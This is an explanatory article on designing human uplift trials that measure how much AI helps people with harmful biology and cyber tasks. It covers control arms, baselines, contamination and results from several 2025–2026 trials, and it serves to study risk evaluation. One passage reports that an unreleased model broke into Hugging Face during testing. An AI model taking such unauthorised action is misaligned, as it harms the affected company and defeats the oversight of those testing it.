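# Choosing baselines and time horizons in studies of AI uplift to harmful tasks

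## What an uplift study measures

An uplift study, or human uplift study, is an experiment that measures how much better people perform a task with access to an AI system than without it. Most are randomised controlled trials, the design medical researchers use to test drugs. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run such studies, in fields including education, law and software. Of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, six concerned biology, and seven aimed at least partly to measure whether AI could help someone do serious harm.

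Participants in studies of harmful tasks work on stand-ins rather than building weapons or attacking real targets. These stand-ins include laboratory exercises that involve similar steps, practice computer systems to break into, and written plans that experts mark. Governments and AI developers use the results when they decide whether a model is safe to release and what safeguards it needs.

"Uplift" means the change in performance caused by access to an AI system, compared with a stated alternative. It can be zero or negative, and Paskov and colleagues point out that some studies have found no improvement.

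### Two possible outcomes, one of them unseen

Before a study starts, each participant has two possible outcomes. Write Y(1) for the result the person would get with AI and Y(0) for the result without it, where 1 stands for success and 0 for failure. The uplift for that person is:

Y(1) − Y(0)

For one person attempting a task, uplift is the outcome with AI minus the outcome without it, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Uplift is therefore 1 if AI turns a failure into a success, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 if it turns a success into a failure. Statisticians call this the potential outcomes framework. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, because the first attempt changes the conditions of the second. Someone who spends two days on a plan without AI and then repeats the exercise with it starts the second attempt with two days of practice.

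Uplift for a single person is therefore out of reach, but the average over many people is not:

average uplift = (average of Y(1) over everyone) − (average of Y(0) over everyone)

An uplift study compares the average for a group with AI to the average for the control arm, the group that works without the AI being tested. The comparison is valid only if the two groups are alike at the start. Random assignment makes them alike, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow.

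Suppose that half the people in a study are skilled, and succeed 30% of the time without AI and 40% with it. The other half are unskilled, and succeed 5% of the time without AI and 15% with it. AI therefore adds 10 percentage points for everyone. If people choose for themselves, and all the skilled people use AI while all the unskilled people go without, the AI users succeed 40% of the time and the rest 5%. The apparent uplift is 35 points, but 25 of those come from the difference in skill. If the study assigns AI access at random instead, each group is about half skilled and half unskilled. The AI group then succeeds about 27.5% of the time and the control group about 17.5%, so the measured difference is close to the true uplift of 10 points.

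Researchers also need to assign participants to groups at random, using a method they cannot influence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by the research organisation Active Site in a wet lab, a laboratory for physical work with cells and DNA. An independent statistician drew the assignments using a public source of random numbers, so no researcher could steer a promising participant into one group. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that was only partly randomised. It randomly assigned 47 participants with technical backgrounds, while ten from other fields switched between AI and no AI from one task to the next in a fixed order. Switching is useful because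 it compares people with themselves, but it does so on different tasks, so the comparison depends on the two sets of tasks being about equally hard.

Random assignment makes the groups alike only at the start of a study. If frustrated participants leave and researchers drop them from the analysis, the remaining groups may no longer be alike. For this reason, Hong and colleagues kept all 153 participants in their main analysis, including 25 who quit early or missed too many sessions.

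An uplift study measures the effect of *access* to an AI system, which depends on more than the quality of the software. Some people in the AI group hardly use it. Participants also know which group they are in, and those who expect help may behave differently. Zhang and colleagues note that no placebo exists for a chatbot. The product can also change during a study. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted four launches of new frontier models during the Active Site trial. Paskov and colleagues argue that an update which reaches the whole AI group at once can leave the comparison fair, but the result then applies to a changing product over a period of time.

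### Risk ratio and risk difference

Let p₁ be the success rate with AI and p₀ the success rate in the control arm. There are two common ways to compare them:

risk ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

risk difference = p₁ − p₀

The names come from medicine, where the outcome is often an illness. Here "risk" means the chance that a participant succeeds. The table also includes a third measure, the odds ratio, because some studies report it. If the chance of success is p, the odds of success are p ÷ (1 − p). The odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it.

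| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Risk difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points | 5.2 |
| 10% | 50% | 5 | 40 points | 9 |
| 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 40 points | 9 |

In the first two rows, AI multiplies the success rate by five, but out of 1,000 people who try, it produces 40 extra successes in the first case and 400 in the second. Anyone concerned with how many more people could cause harm needs the difference between the success rates. An analyst who already has an estimate of how often real attempts succeed without AI can multiply it by the ratio to estimate how often they would succeed with AI. This relies on the large assumption that the ratio holds outside the study.

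The control arm's success rate, p₀, limits both measures. The ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ p₀, and the difference cannot exceed 1 − p₀. Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned a hypothetical biological attack, and reported it in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (the safety document that accompanies the model). The control group averaged 25% of the marks and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times. These are average marks, not success rates, but the same limits apply. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was an uplift of five times, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8. With the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only four times and a difference of 0.75. If raw uplift means the difference in scores, no result could have reached either threshold.

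At the other extreme, the ratio becomes unstable when almost nobody in the control arm succeeds. If 4 of 100 people succeed with AI, the ratio is 4 when one of 100 people in the control arm succeeds, 2 when two do, and undefined when none do. Across these cases, the difference ranges only from 2 to 4 percentage points.

A different confusion arises when readers mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio. The two are close when success is rare, but the odds ratio is much larger when success is common. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than the control group, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so the risk ratio is roughly 3.5 and the difference is about 12 percentage points.

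A difference in success rates is also incomplete alone, because readers need the control arm's rate to work out the relative increase. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial by the US research institution RAND, in which most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant. For novices on the easiest of three practice attacks, the estimate was 18 percentage points, which could be a tripling, from 9% to 27%, or an increase of a third, from 54% to 72%.

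### Why an AI system's own score is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score an AI system working alone. Benchmarks are convenient because researchers can rerun them on each new model. But a benchmark score is neither p₁ nor p₀, because no people take part, with or without AI.

A benchmark score can overstate or understate how much AI helps a person. A novice, meaning someone with little or no hands-on experience of the task, may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. Physical skills, which a text benchmark cannot measure, are another obstacle. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person can question several models for hours and keep revising a plan, while most biology benchmarks score a single reply. Even so, AI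 alone often beat the novices who were using it in their study. A high benchmark score also doesn't show how well the control arm would do. If a good web search turns up the same answer, AI may add very little.

Developers could nonetheless use benchmarks to help rule out serious risk as long as AI systems did worse than experts on biology questions. METR describes how this stopped working in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Epoch AI, a research group, found that most publicly described multiple-choice benchmarks on biological risk had saturated, meaning that AI systems scored close to the maximum and clearly above experts. These high scores did not show whether a beginner with one of these systems could do anything new at a laboratory bench.

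Developers turned to human trials to measure uplift. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that a quiz is not enough, and that evaluations should involve real people in situations close to the threat and compare AI with the most accessible alternative, the internet. Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people found no evidence of uplift. Few other developers had published anything similar by July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with a human uplift trial. Some trials stay private, however. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees did not expect to publish three of their 16 studies, because of proprietary or security concerns.

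Larger trials with outside funding followed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the Active Site trial, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, commissioned RAND's trial. In May 2026, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposed common standards adapted from fields with a longer history of such trials.

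### The choices that define a study

A study of a harmful task should start from a threat model, an explicit description of who might cause harm, what skills and resources they have, and how they would do it. The researchers then make several design choices, each of which can change the measured uplift even if the AI stays the same.

The first is what people in the control arm may use. Many trials have an internet-only control, in which participants may search the web but not use AI chatbots or AI search summaries. The control arm is distinct from the *baseline*, which is the reference point for interpreting the result. Anthropic, for example, gave the control group in its planning trial basic internet resources, but makes its wider judgements about uplift relative to the tools of 2023.

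Researchers must also decide who takes part. Real attackers do not volunteer, so students, contractors or professional biologists stand in for them. The measured uplift depends on their skill and on elicitation, which means using good prompts, tools and practice to bring out an AI system's full ability.

The task may cover one question, a few stages or a whole project, and participants may have an hour or several weeks to work on it. If the task is so hard that almost nobody in either group succeeds, the result is a floor effect, which hides any difference that AI might make.

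Finally, researchers have to decide how many results to collect. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists, and it is lower when groups are small or successes are rare. Record length, a related quantity, is the number of independent results researchers need to tell performance from luck.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

The word "horizon" has more than one meaning in this literature. When Hong and colleagues contrast the short-horizon tasks in benchmarks with laboratory work, they mean *task span*, how much of a harmful project the task covers. Zhang and colleagues use extended time horizons to mean *time allowed*, how long participants may work before the study stops counting. A third meaning is *how long a finding stays true* as AI systems and their users improve.

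Studies vary separately in how much of a task they cover, how long participants have, and how long the findings stay current. Anthropic's planning trial covered an entire route to a weapon, but only on paper and in two days at most. Active Site gave participants eight weeks for a handful of laboratory stages. Participants in the RAND trial had eight hours, and the findings were out of date within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports a retest of the same challenges with newer AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour.

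### The main trials

The table lists the main trials of 2025 and 2026. Its last two rows come from Anthropic's 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and concern biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence.

| Trial | Participants | Control arm | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site wet-lab trial, Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet only | 39 four-hour sessions over 8 weeks |
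| RAND cyber trial, Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical participants | No AI access | 8 hours |
| Scale AI and SecureBio trial, Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet only | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Planning trial, Anthropic | Novices, in groups of 8–10 | Basic internet resources | Up to 2 days |
| Expert virology trial, Anthropic | PhD-level biologists, 12 with the new model and 6 in the control arm | Internet only | 16 hours |
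| Expert scenario trial, Anthropic | 10 PhD-level biologists | None described | Up to 16 hours |

Anthropic calls the last of these an uplift trial, but doesn't describe a group that worked without AI. Expert graders found the plans consistent with results from earlier models. That is evidence about the quality of the plans, but it doesn't estimate what the same ten biologists would have produced without AI.

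## What the comparison group is allowed to use

The uplift a study reports depends on what the control arm may use as well as on how often the AI group succeeds. Paskov and colleagues heard of wide differences in what studies allow. Some allowed only basic internet search or other tools without AI, while others gave the control arm a human expert or different software. One interviewee pointed out that people in a control arm always have some technology. Programmers had automatic code completion before they had AI assistants, for example, so a trial of an assistant measures what it adds to the older tools.

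### What each control arm measures

In a hypothetical trial, 40% of participants complete a task using the internet and a new AI model. The developer has turned off the model's safeguards for the study so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. The table uses invented success rates to show how the uplift changes with the control arm.

| What the control arm may use | Control arm's success rate | Risk ratio | Risk difference | What the comparison measures |
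|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside information | 5% | 8.0 | 35 points | Combined effect of AI and the internet |
| Internet without AI | 20% | 2.0 | 20 points | Total effect of AI |
| Ordinary internet, with AI search summaries | 25% | 1.6 | 15 points | What a full AI model adds to everyday searching |
| The new model with safeguards on | 30% | 1.33 | 10 points | Effect of removing safeguards |
| A freely downloadable model | 32% | 1.25 | 8 points | What the new model adds to AI that nobody can withdraw |
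| The previous commercial model, safeguards off | 36% | 1.11 | 4 points | Added effect of one release |
| Internet and a human expert | 50% | 0.8 | −10 points | Whether AI can replace an expert adviser |

The new model's uplift over the internet alone is a factor of 2.0, or 200 extra successes among 1,000 people who try. Its uplift over a freely downloadable model is a factor of 1.25, or 80 extra successes. Both figures are correct and come from the same treated group. The downloadable model raises the internet-only success rate by a factor of 1.6, and the new model raises that rate by a further factor of 1.25, which gives 1.6 × 1.25 = 2.0.

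A control group with no outside information works for testing what people already know. In a misuse study, it exaggerates AI's contribution, because the measured uplift includes everything participants would have found with an ordinary search.

The web alone can be a strong baseline. In the Active Site laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues report that 55% of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, a skill traditionally learned from a mentor.

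Search engines now place AI-written summaries above their ordinary results, so a control group with unrestricted internet access already has some AI help. A trial with this control group measures what a full AI model adds to ordinary searching, which may be what the researchers want to know. If they want to measure the total effect of AI, they will underestimate it unless they block the summaries.

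Anyone can copy a freely downloadable model, and its developer cannot take it back. Comparing a new model with a downloadable one helps to estimate *marginal risk*, the extra risk that a release creates given what people can already obtain. If the developer in the example withholds the new model, people can still succeed 32% of the time, so releasing it would add only 8 points. This assumes that they would find the downloadable model, have the equipment to run it and use it as well as the trial participants did. If only half of them would, and the rest would use the internet instead, their average success rate without the new model would be 26%, and releasing it would add 14 points.

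To isolate the effect of removing safeguards, researchers have to give both groups the same model and leave the safeguards on for one of them. In the table, safeguards lower the success rate from 40% to 30%. A determined user could get back to 32% by switching to the downloadable model, so in practice the safeguards would lower the success rate by 8 percentage points, not 10. In the Active Site trial, the AI group used models without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, and the control group had no AI. The trial therefore measured the effect of unfiltered AI, but not how much of that effect the filters would have prevented.

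A developer that already sells one model may want to know what the next one adds. Here too, both groups need the same safeguards, or the comparison will mix the effect of a better model with the effect of missing filters. The older model is also a less durable alternative than a downloadable one, because its developer can retire it.

A control arm whose participants can consult a human expert tests whether AI can replace a knowledgeable adviser. A study that instead compares participants with experts doing the task themselves uses expert performance as a benchmark. In the example, people with an adviser do better than people with AI, so uplift relative to the adviser group is negative, even though AI doubles the internet-only success rate. AI could still matter a lot to someone who cannot find an expert willing to help, so the threat model should guide the choice of control.

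A missing comparison is hard to add afterwards. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described reviewers asking for results with another model. That means recruiting new people, which is harder than rerunning a benchmark. A trial can include several control arms from the start, but a stronger control leaves a smaller difference, which takes more participants to detect.

### Fixed and moving baselines

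People comparing uplift results over several years face a similar choice. A *fixed baseline* uses the tools available at one date, such as 2021, while a *moving baseline* uses whatever people can currently obtain.

The argument for a moving baseline is that it matches what attackers could use if the new model were not released. A developer cannot withdraw models that other companies have already published, and a would-be attacker will not ignore them. Paskov and colleagues warn that comparisons with outdated baselines may no longer reflect realistic conditions.

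One interviewee was concerned about a "boiling frog" problem, in which a gradually rising reference point conceals a large change in absolute ability. Suppose that 20% of people succeed with the internet alone, and that five successive AI models raise the rate to 24%, 28%, 32%, 36% and 40%. Measured against the previous rate, no model has an uplift of more than 1.2 times, but the fifth has an uplift of 2.0 times over the internet alone. Five reviews could each correctly conclude that the latest release added little, while the share of people able to complete the task doubled.

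The five models can come from different companies. With a moving baseline, the marginal uplift of every competing model falls when one developer publishes a powerful model with weak safeguards. Those competing models can then look less dangerous even though nobody is any safer.

A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, captures the total uplift since that date, but it doesn't reflect the tools people have now. Once AI models far exceed the 2021 tools, every new release will pass a yes-or-no test of whether it beats them, however little it improves on earlier models. The test also gives a developer little help in deciding whether withholding a model would prevent any harm.

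Researchers also cannot recreate 2021 in an experiment. They can block chatbots, but the rest of the web includes years of newer papers, videos and AI-written text, and participants may have learned some of what they know from AI. An internet-only control group is the nearest practical substitute for a 2021 baseline. It would probably perform somewhat better than a real 2021 group, which would make the total effect of AI look smaller than it is.

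The two baselines serve different decisions. A government planning its defences needs to know how much AI has added in total, whereas a developer deciding on one release also needs to know how much that release would add. It is a mistake to use a small addition from one release as evidence that the total is small. Publishing every group's success rate makes this harder to do, because readers can then calculate both figures.

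Paskov and colleagues suggested that researchers always state which tool or way of working the AI displaces, and choose the control and baseline to suit the decision that the results will inform. They also proposed standard sets of controls for common settings, to make studies easier to compare. Their advice draws on interviews with the 16 experts who agreed to take part, out of 53 approached in 2025. Only one of the 16 worked for an AI company, so the interviews are more informative about academic and independent studies than about the trials that developers run privately.

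### Baselines in developers' frameworks

AI developers publish frameworks that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a fixed baseline for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". That baseline excludes ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, and every later chatbot. OpenAI also mentions 2021 in one of its five criteria for deciding which risks to track, which requires the harm to be "net new". This means that nobody could cause it in the same way without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021.

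Other parts of the framework use different reference points. For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI compares its researchers' performance with their own 2024 baseline. For cyberattacks, it gives no date, and a model reaches the High threshold if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale operations. If "existing" means existing when the model is assessed, the baseline moves, because a bottleneck that a new hacking tool has already removed no longer counts for the next model.

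OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' deployments when it judges whether OpenAI's own protections are sufficient. Under a clause on marginal risk, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a model that has dangerous abilities but lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

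For biology, OpenAI thus combines a fixed baseline for a model's abilities with a partly moving one for its safeguards. The conditions make a sudden drop in standards less likely, but they still allow a gradual decline. As its least careful competitor's standards fell, a company could lower its own while staying slightly ahead, and find each time that the latest change made no meaningful difference to overall risk.

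The 2021 baseline may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI considered the framework a poor fit for the systems it was building. The reported causes were the cyber ability of a forthcoming model, Astra, and a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by an unreleased model during testing. Neither concerned the biology baseline. Two weeks later, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It linked to the April 2025 update, so OpenAI appears to have still been using the version with the 2021 baseline.

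The same wording appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework uses the comparison with 2021 to define Tier 2 of the risks from biological and chemical weapons. The description of Tier 1, which has no date, covers models with "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines". Search engines now include AI summaries, and publicly available information arguably includes whatever a downloadable model can produce. A new model could therefore meet both descriptions by being hardly better than today's free alternatives but far better than the tools of 2021.

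Anthropic, by contrast, compares its models with the tools available in 2023. If those include that year's chatbots, the same model would normally show less uplift by Anthropic's measure than by OpenAI's. The two companies' claims that a model provides "significant" or "meaningful" uplift would not be directly comparable even if they tested their models in the same way.

A threshold with a fixed date can still be vague in other ways. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, points out that the biology threshold does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to create a threat.

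### Keeping AI out of the control arm

Researchers who choose an internet-only control then have to enforce it. Paskov and colleagues call it *contamination* when people in the control arm use forbidden AI tools, and *spillover* when the benefits of AI reach the control arm indirectly, for instance when someone in the AI group passes on a useful method. One interviewee expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where the control group usually has no way to obtain the drug. Many people in an uplift study, by contrast, have a chatbot on their own phone.

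Contamination usually makes uplift look smaller than it is. Suppose that a share *c* of the control arm secretly uses AI and gains its full benefit:

measured difference = (1 − c) × true difference

If AI raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, and 10% of the control arm uses it against the rules, the control arm's success rate rises to 22%. The measured difference falls from 20 percentage points to 18, and the risk ratio falls from 2.0 to about 1.8.

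Hong and colleagues took several steps to prevent this in the Active Site trial. Participants worked on laptops and phones that the study provided. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked every language-model tool the team knew of, including AI summaries in search results. The control arm could use search engines, research databases, online courses, textbooks and videos. The two groups worked in separate spaces, and software recorded which websites and applications participants used. The rules also barred participants from studying the laboratory topics at home, where the researchers could not block anything.

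Participants could read discussion forums, question-and-answer sites and social media, but could not post, comment or vote. The researchers also blocked email and messaging apps. These rules stopped both groups from asking other people for help, but they probably hindered the control group more. Participants with a chatbot could still ask questions about their own experiment, while those without one could only search for questions that someone else had asked. A novice outside the trial could post on a forum and wait for a reply, so the ban may have made AI look more useful than it would be to that person. The ban better fits a threat model in which the attacker avoids asking strangers for fear of attracting attention.

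In surveys at the end of the trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm reported using AI for the study, in no more than a quarter of the sessions. If the benefit of AI is proportional to how often people use it, this use would have reduced the measured difference by only about 1% (4/76 × 1/4). One good answer at the right moment could matter more than that, but excluding those four people did not change any of the trial's conclusions. The larger uncertainty is whether everyone answered the surveys honestly.

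Some interviewees in the Paskov study suggested encouraging honesty with an amnesty, a period after the trial when participants can admit to using AI without penalty. Others recommended monitoring the control arm, recruiting from different places, or scheduling the groups at different times so that they don't meet. Paying participants for success can make their motivation more realistic, but it also gives the control arm a reason to cheat.

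Limits on what the comparison group can use become harder to enforce as a study becomes more realistic. Over eight weeks, participants have many chances to talk to each other or consult a chatbot at home. Researchers can supervise a single afternoon closely, but people may use AI differently when they have weeks to learn what it does well.

### Participants who know which group they are in

A chatbot has no placebo, so participants can tell whether they have AI, and their beliefs about it can change how they perform, separately from anything the AI does. Paskov and colleagues call these changes *expectancy effects*. Someone who expects help may persist longer or trust a bad answer. Someone in the control arm may become discouraged or work harder to make up for the disadvantage.

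Researchers can at least hide who was in which group from the people who judge the results. In the Active Site trial, two coordinators collected the laboratory samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples before anyone assessed them. The assessors and data analysts did not know which participants had used AI. This protects the scoring from bias but does not affect how participants behave in the lab.

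Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the control arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people in the AI group became less convinced that it had. There is little sign that disappointment drove people out of the control arm, where 12 of 76 left early or missed too many sessions, compared with 13 of 77 in the AI group. The two groups also reported similar levels of frustration and effort throughout, which does not rule out an effect on performance but makes a large one less likely.

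Participants' expectations are a distortion if the study is meant to isolate the software's ability. Researchers who want to predict what people would achieve outside the laboratory may prefer to include them, since a real attacker also knows when AI is helping.

Giving the control group an older model can reduce bias from participants' expectations. Researchers can put the old and new models behind the same interface and withhold their names. Participants may guess which one they have from the quality of its answers, but they start with the same expectations. Researchers can use this design to measure what a new release adds, but not the total effect of AI, because that requires a control group without AI.

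## Experts, novices and AI working alone

Experts can serve two purposes in an uplift study. They can take the same test as the novices, so that readers can compare novices who used AI with experts. Researchers can also give AI to some experts and not others, to measure how much it adds to what experts already know.

The two designs support different claims. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems, the novices whom Zhang and colleagues studied scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI. Experts without AI averaged 22.2%. The first two figures give the uplift, a more than fivefold increase in the novices' score. The last two are the basis for saying that novices with AI now match experts. Novices with AI could match experts even if AI had added very little, provided they were nearly as good to begin with. They could also remain far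 behind after a large uplift, as they would have here if AI had doubled their score from 5% to 10%. Neither comparison shows how well the experts would have done with AI.

### Eight sets of biology tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared novices, experts and AI systems on the same eight task sets, which included multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, short research problems, programming tasks and one long planning exercise in virology. Novices in the AI group could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

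The study's odds ratio of 4.16 has a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. If the control arm's accuracy was 5%, that interval puts accuracy with AI between 12% and 27%, so even the low end is more than double the control arm's rate.

AI helped on seven of the eight sets. The exception was the virology planning exercise, where the control arm averaged 58% and the AI arm 53%, a difference small enough to be chance. This exercise also had the study's longest time limit, 13 hours. Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving everyone the key scientific paper made the exercise easier for the control arm, which didn't have to find it.

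The comparison with experts rests on only ten of the study's 57 participants. These ten, who had backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, gave all the answers to the question sets that have expert scores. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, did the programming tasks and the planning exercise. The ten made a few hundred attempts at the questions, so one person's habits could affect dozens of answers. Some participants had experience of testing language models or writing prompts, so they were beginners in biology but not necessarily in using AI.

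### How the experts got their scores

Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On questions about working with human pathogens, the novices scored 41.3% and the experts 31.0%. The experts did better on molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

The two groups worked under different conditions. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on these sets. Experts could consult anything except AI and their colleagues. The novices mostly earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, and Zhang and colleagues describe no incentive scheme for the experts.

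Extra time cannot explain the novices' improvement, because the control arm had the same hour and a half and scored only 5.1% on the virology test. But the extra time could explain part of the novices' lead over the experts, which was 5.5 percentage points on that test. An expert with another hour to read papers might have scored as high. A fairer comparison would give everyone the same time and include a group of experts with AI.

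A question on the virology test lists several statements, and a person gets credit only for selecting every true one and no false ones. If a question has five statements and an expert independently judges each correctly 75% of the time, the expert gets the whole question right 24% of the time (0.75⁵). Someone who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time gets full credit 59% of the time. A low expert average therefore doesn't mean that experts know little about virology, and a large gap in scores can come from a much smaller gap in knowledge.

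AI developers judge their models against the same expert average, about 22%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a score of 48%. Anthropic later reported 57% for Claude Mythos Preview and 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic treats reaching the expert average as notable, but all three models easily exceed it, so it no longer helps to tell them apart.

### When the novice makes the AI worse

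In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices using AI often did worse than AI alone. On molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49%, nearly twice the novices' score. On LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about biology research, it scored 61% and the novices scored 42%.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a novice replaces a share *s* of the AI's answers with their own, and does so equally often whether the AI is right or wrong:

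combined accuracy = (1 − s) × AI's accuracy + s × novice's own accuracy

If the AI is right half the time, the novice alone is right 5% of the time, and the novice overrules the AI on 40% of questions, their combined accuracy is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5% = 32%. The novice improves on the AI only by being better than average at noticing which answers are wrong. About 83% of the novices tried to check the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, but those who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. Novices were also overconfident with or without AI. When those with AI said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time.

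The novices did outscore the best model working alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, by 28% to 21%. That could be a real benefit of combining a person with AI, but the evidence is weak because some participants had found questions from this set posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting answers early for that reason.

Comparisons with AI alone also depend on how refusals are scored and what resources the AI is given. In the long virology exercise, two of the four models refused most or all of the requests, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as zero. That lowered the average for AI alone without showing that the models lacked the knowledge. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk, suggests that the model might have scored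 higher with more resources in one test of designing genetic sequences. People had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on using tools and a fixed allowance of text. By its estimate, people received two to ten times the model's resources, measured in money.

If AI alone does better than novices with AI, the measured uplift reflects how people used the system during the study, and could rise if users were trained, even with the same model. For a written task, the AI's score alone is roughly what a novice could achieve by trusting it completely. The newer agents that solved RAND's practice attacks suggest that the person may hardly matter for some computer tasks.

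### Trials with PhD-level biologists

Anthropic has run several trials with biologists as participants. In the Opus 4.5 trial, PhD-level experts wrote a detailed plan for producing a difficult virus. Ten had the model, and 11 had only the internet. Anthropic also reported results from two earlier trials, each with its own control arm. The last two columns of the table come from dividing each AI group's score by the reported uplift.

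| Model | Average score with AI | Reported uplift | Control arm's implied score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3% | 1.32 times | 30.5% | 10 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.8% | 1.82 times | 27.4% | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | 1.97 times | 33.9% | 33 points |

Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the ratio of the AI-assisted group's score to the control arm's score barely changed, but the difference between the two scores grew by half. The Opus 4.5 control arm did better than the earlier one, probably because participants had four days instead of two, and a higher control score lowers the ratio. Against the Opus 4 control arm, the Opus 4.5 group's score would have been an uplift of 2.4 times. That comparison would have been unfair, so Anthropic was right to use the matching control arm.

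Before the trial, Anthropic had decided that an uplift of more than two times would be an important sign of increasing ability. The result was 1.97 times, and one more percentage point in the AI group's average would have raised it to the threshold. With 10 people in one group and 11 in the other, the trial was too small to distinguish 1.97 from 2. It makes more sense to read the trial as evidence that AI helped biologists a good deal than as a test that the model narrowly passed or failed.

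Anthropic's other warning sign was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the AI group. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, each of which would ruin the whole procedure. The Opus 4.5 group averaged 5.8, though Anthropic reported the figure as 5.6 in a later document.

For the Mythos Preview trial, Anthropic set a much stricter threshold of fewer than 1.8 critical failures. The 12 biologists using the new model averaged 4.3, which missed this threshold but would have met the earlier one. Anthropic had warned that the earlier threshold was very conservative and might change, and a plan with four critical failures still wouldn't work. But readers who see only that each model fell short of its threshold won't know that the threshold changed.

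The biologists with Mythos Preview also wrote significantly better plans than the six in the control arm. The best plan had two critical failures, and all but two of the plans had at least four. Online summaries disagree about the control arm's average mark, which appears only in a chart, so the failure counts are safer to use.

In the same trial, ten biologists using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, more than the group that had used the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may not have been worse, because results from small groups can vary a lot and different people took part. The Opus 4.6 group also had three days instead of four, although both groups could work for only 16 hours. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five plans as an agent, without a biologist. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as biologists averaged with its help.

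Anthropic changed its approach again for Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026. In one trial, seven PhD chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift, but with only three people in the control arm, the result depends heavily on who they were. Five teams, each combining a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, also planned a hypothetical biological attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, though every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic doesn't describe any comparison teams without AI, so these ratings are the participants' own judgement.

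A third exercise used experts as the baseline and gave them AI too. Six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, designed a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams, and Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had removed the specialists' advantage.

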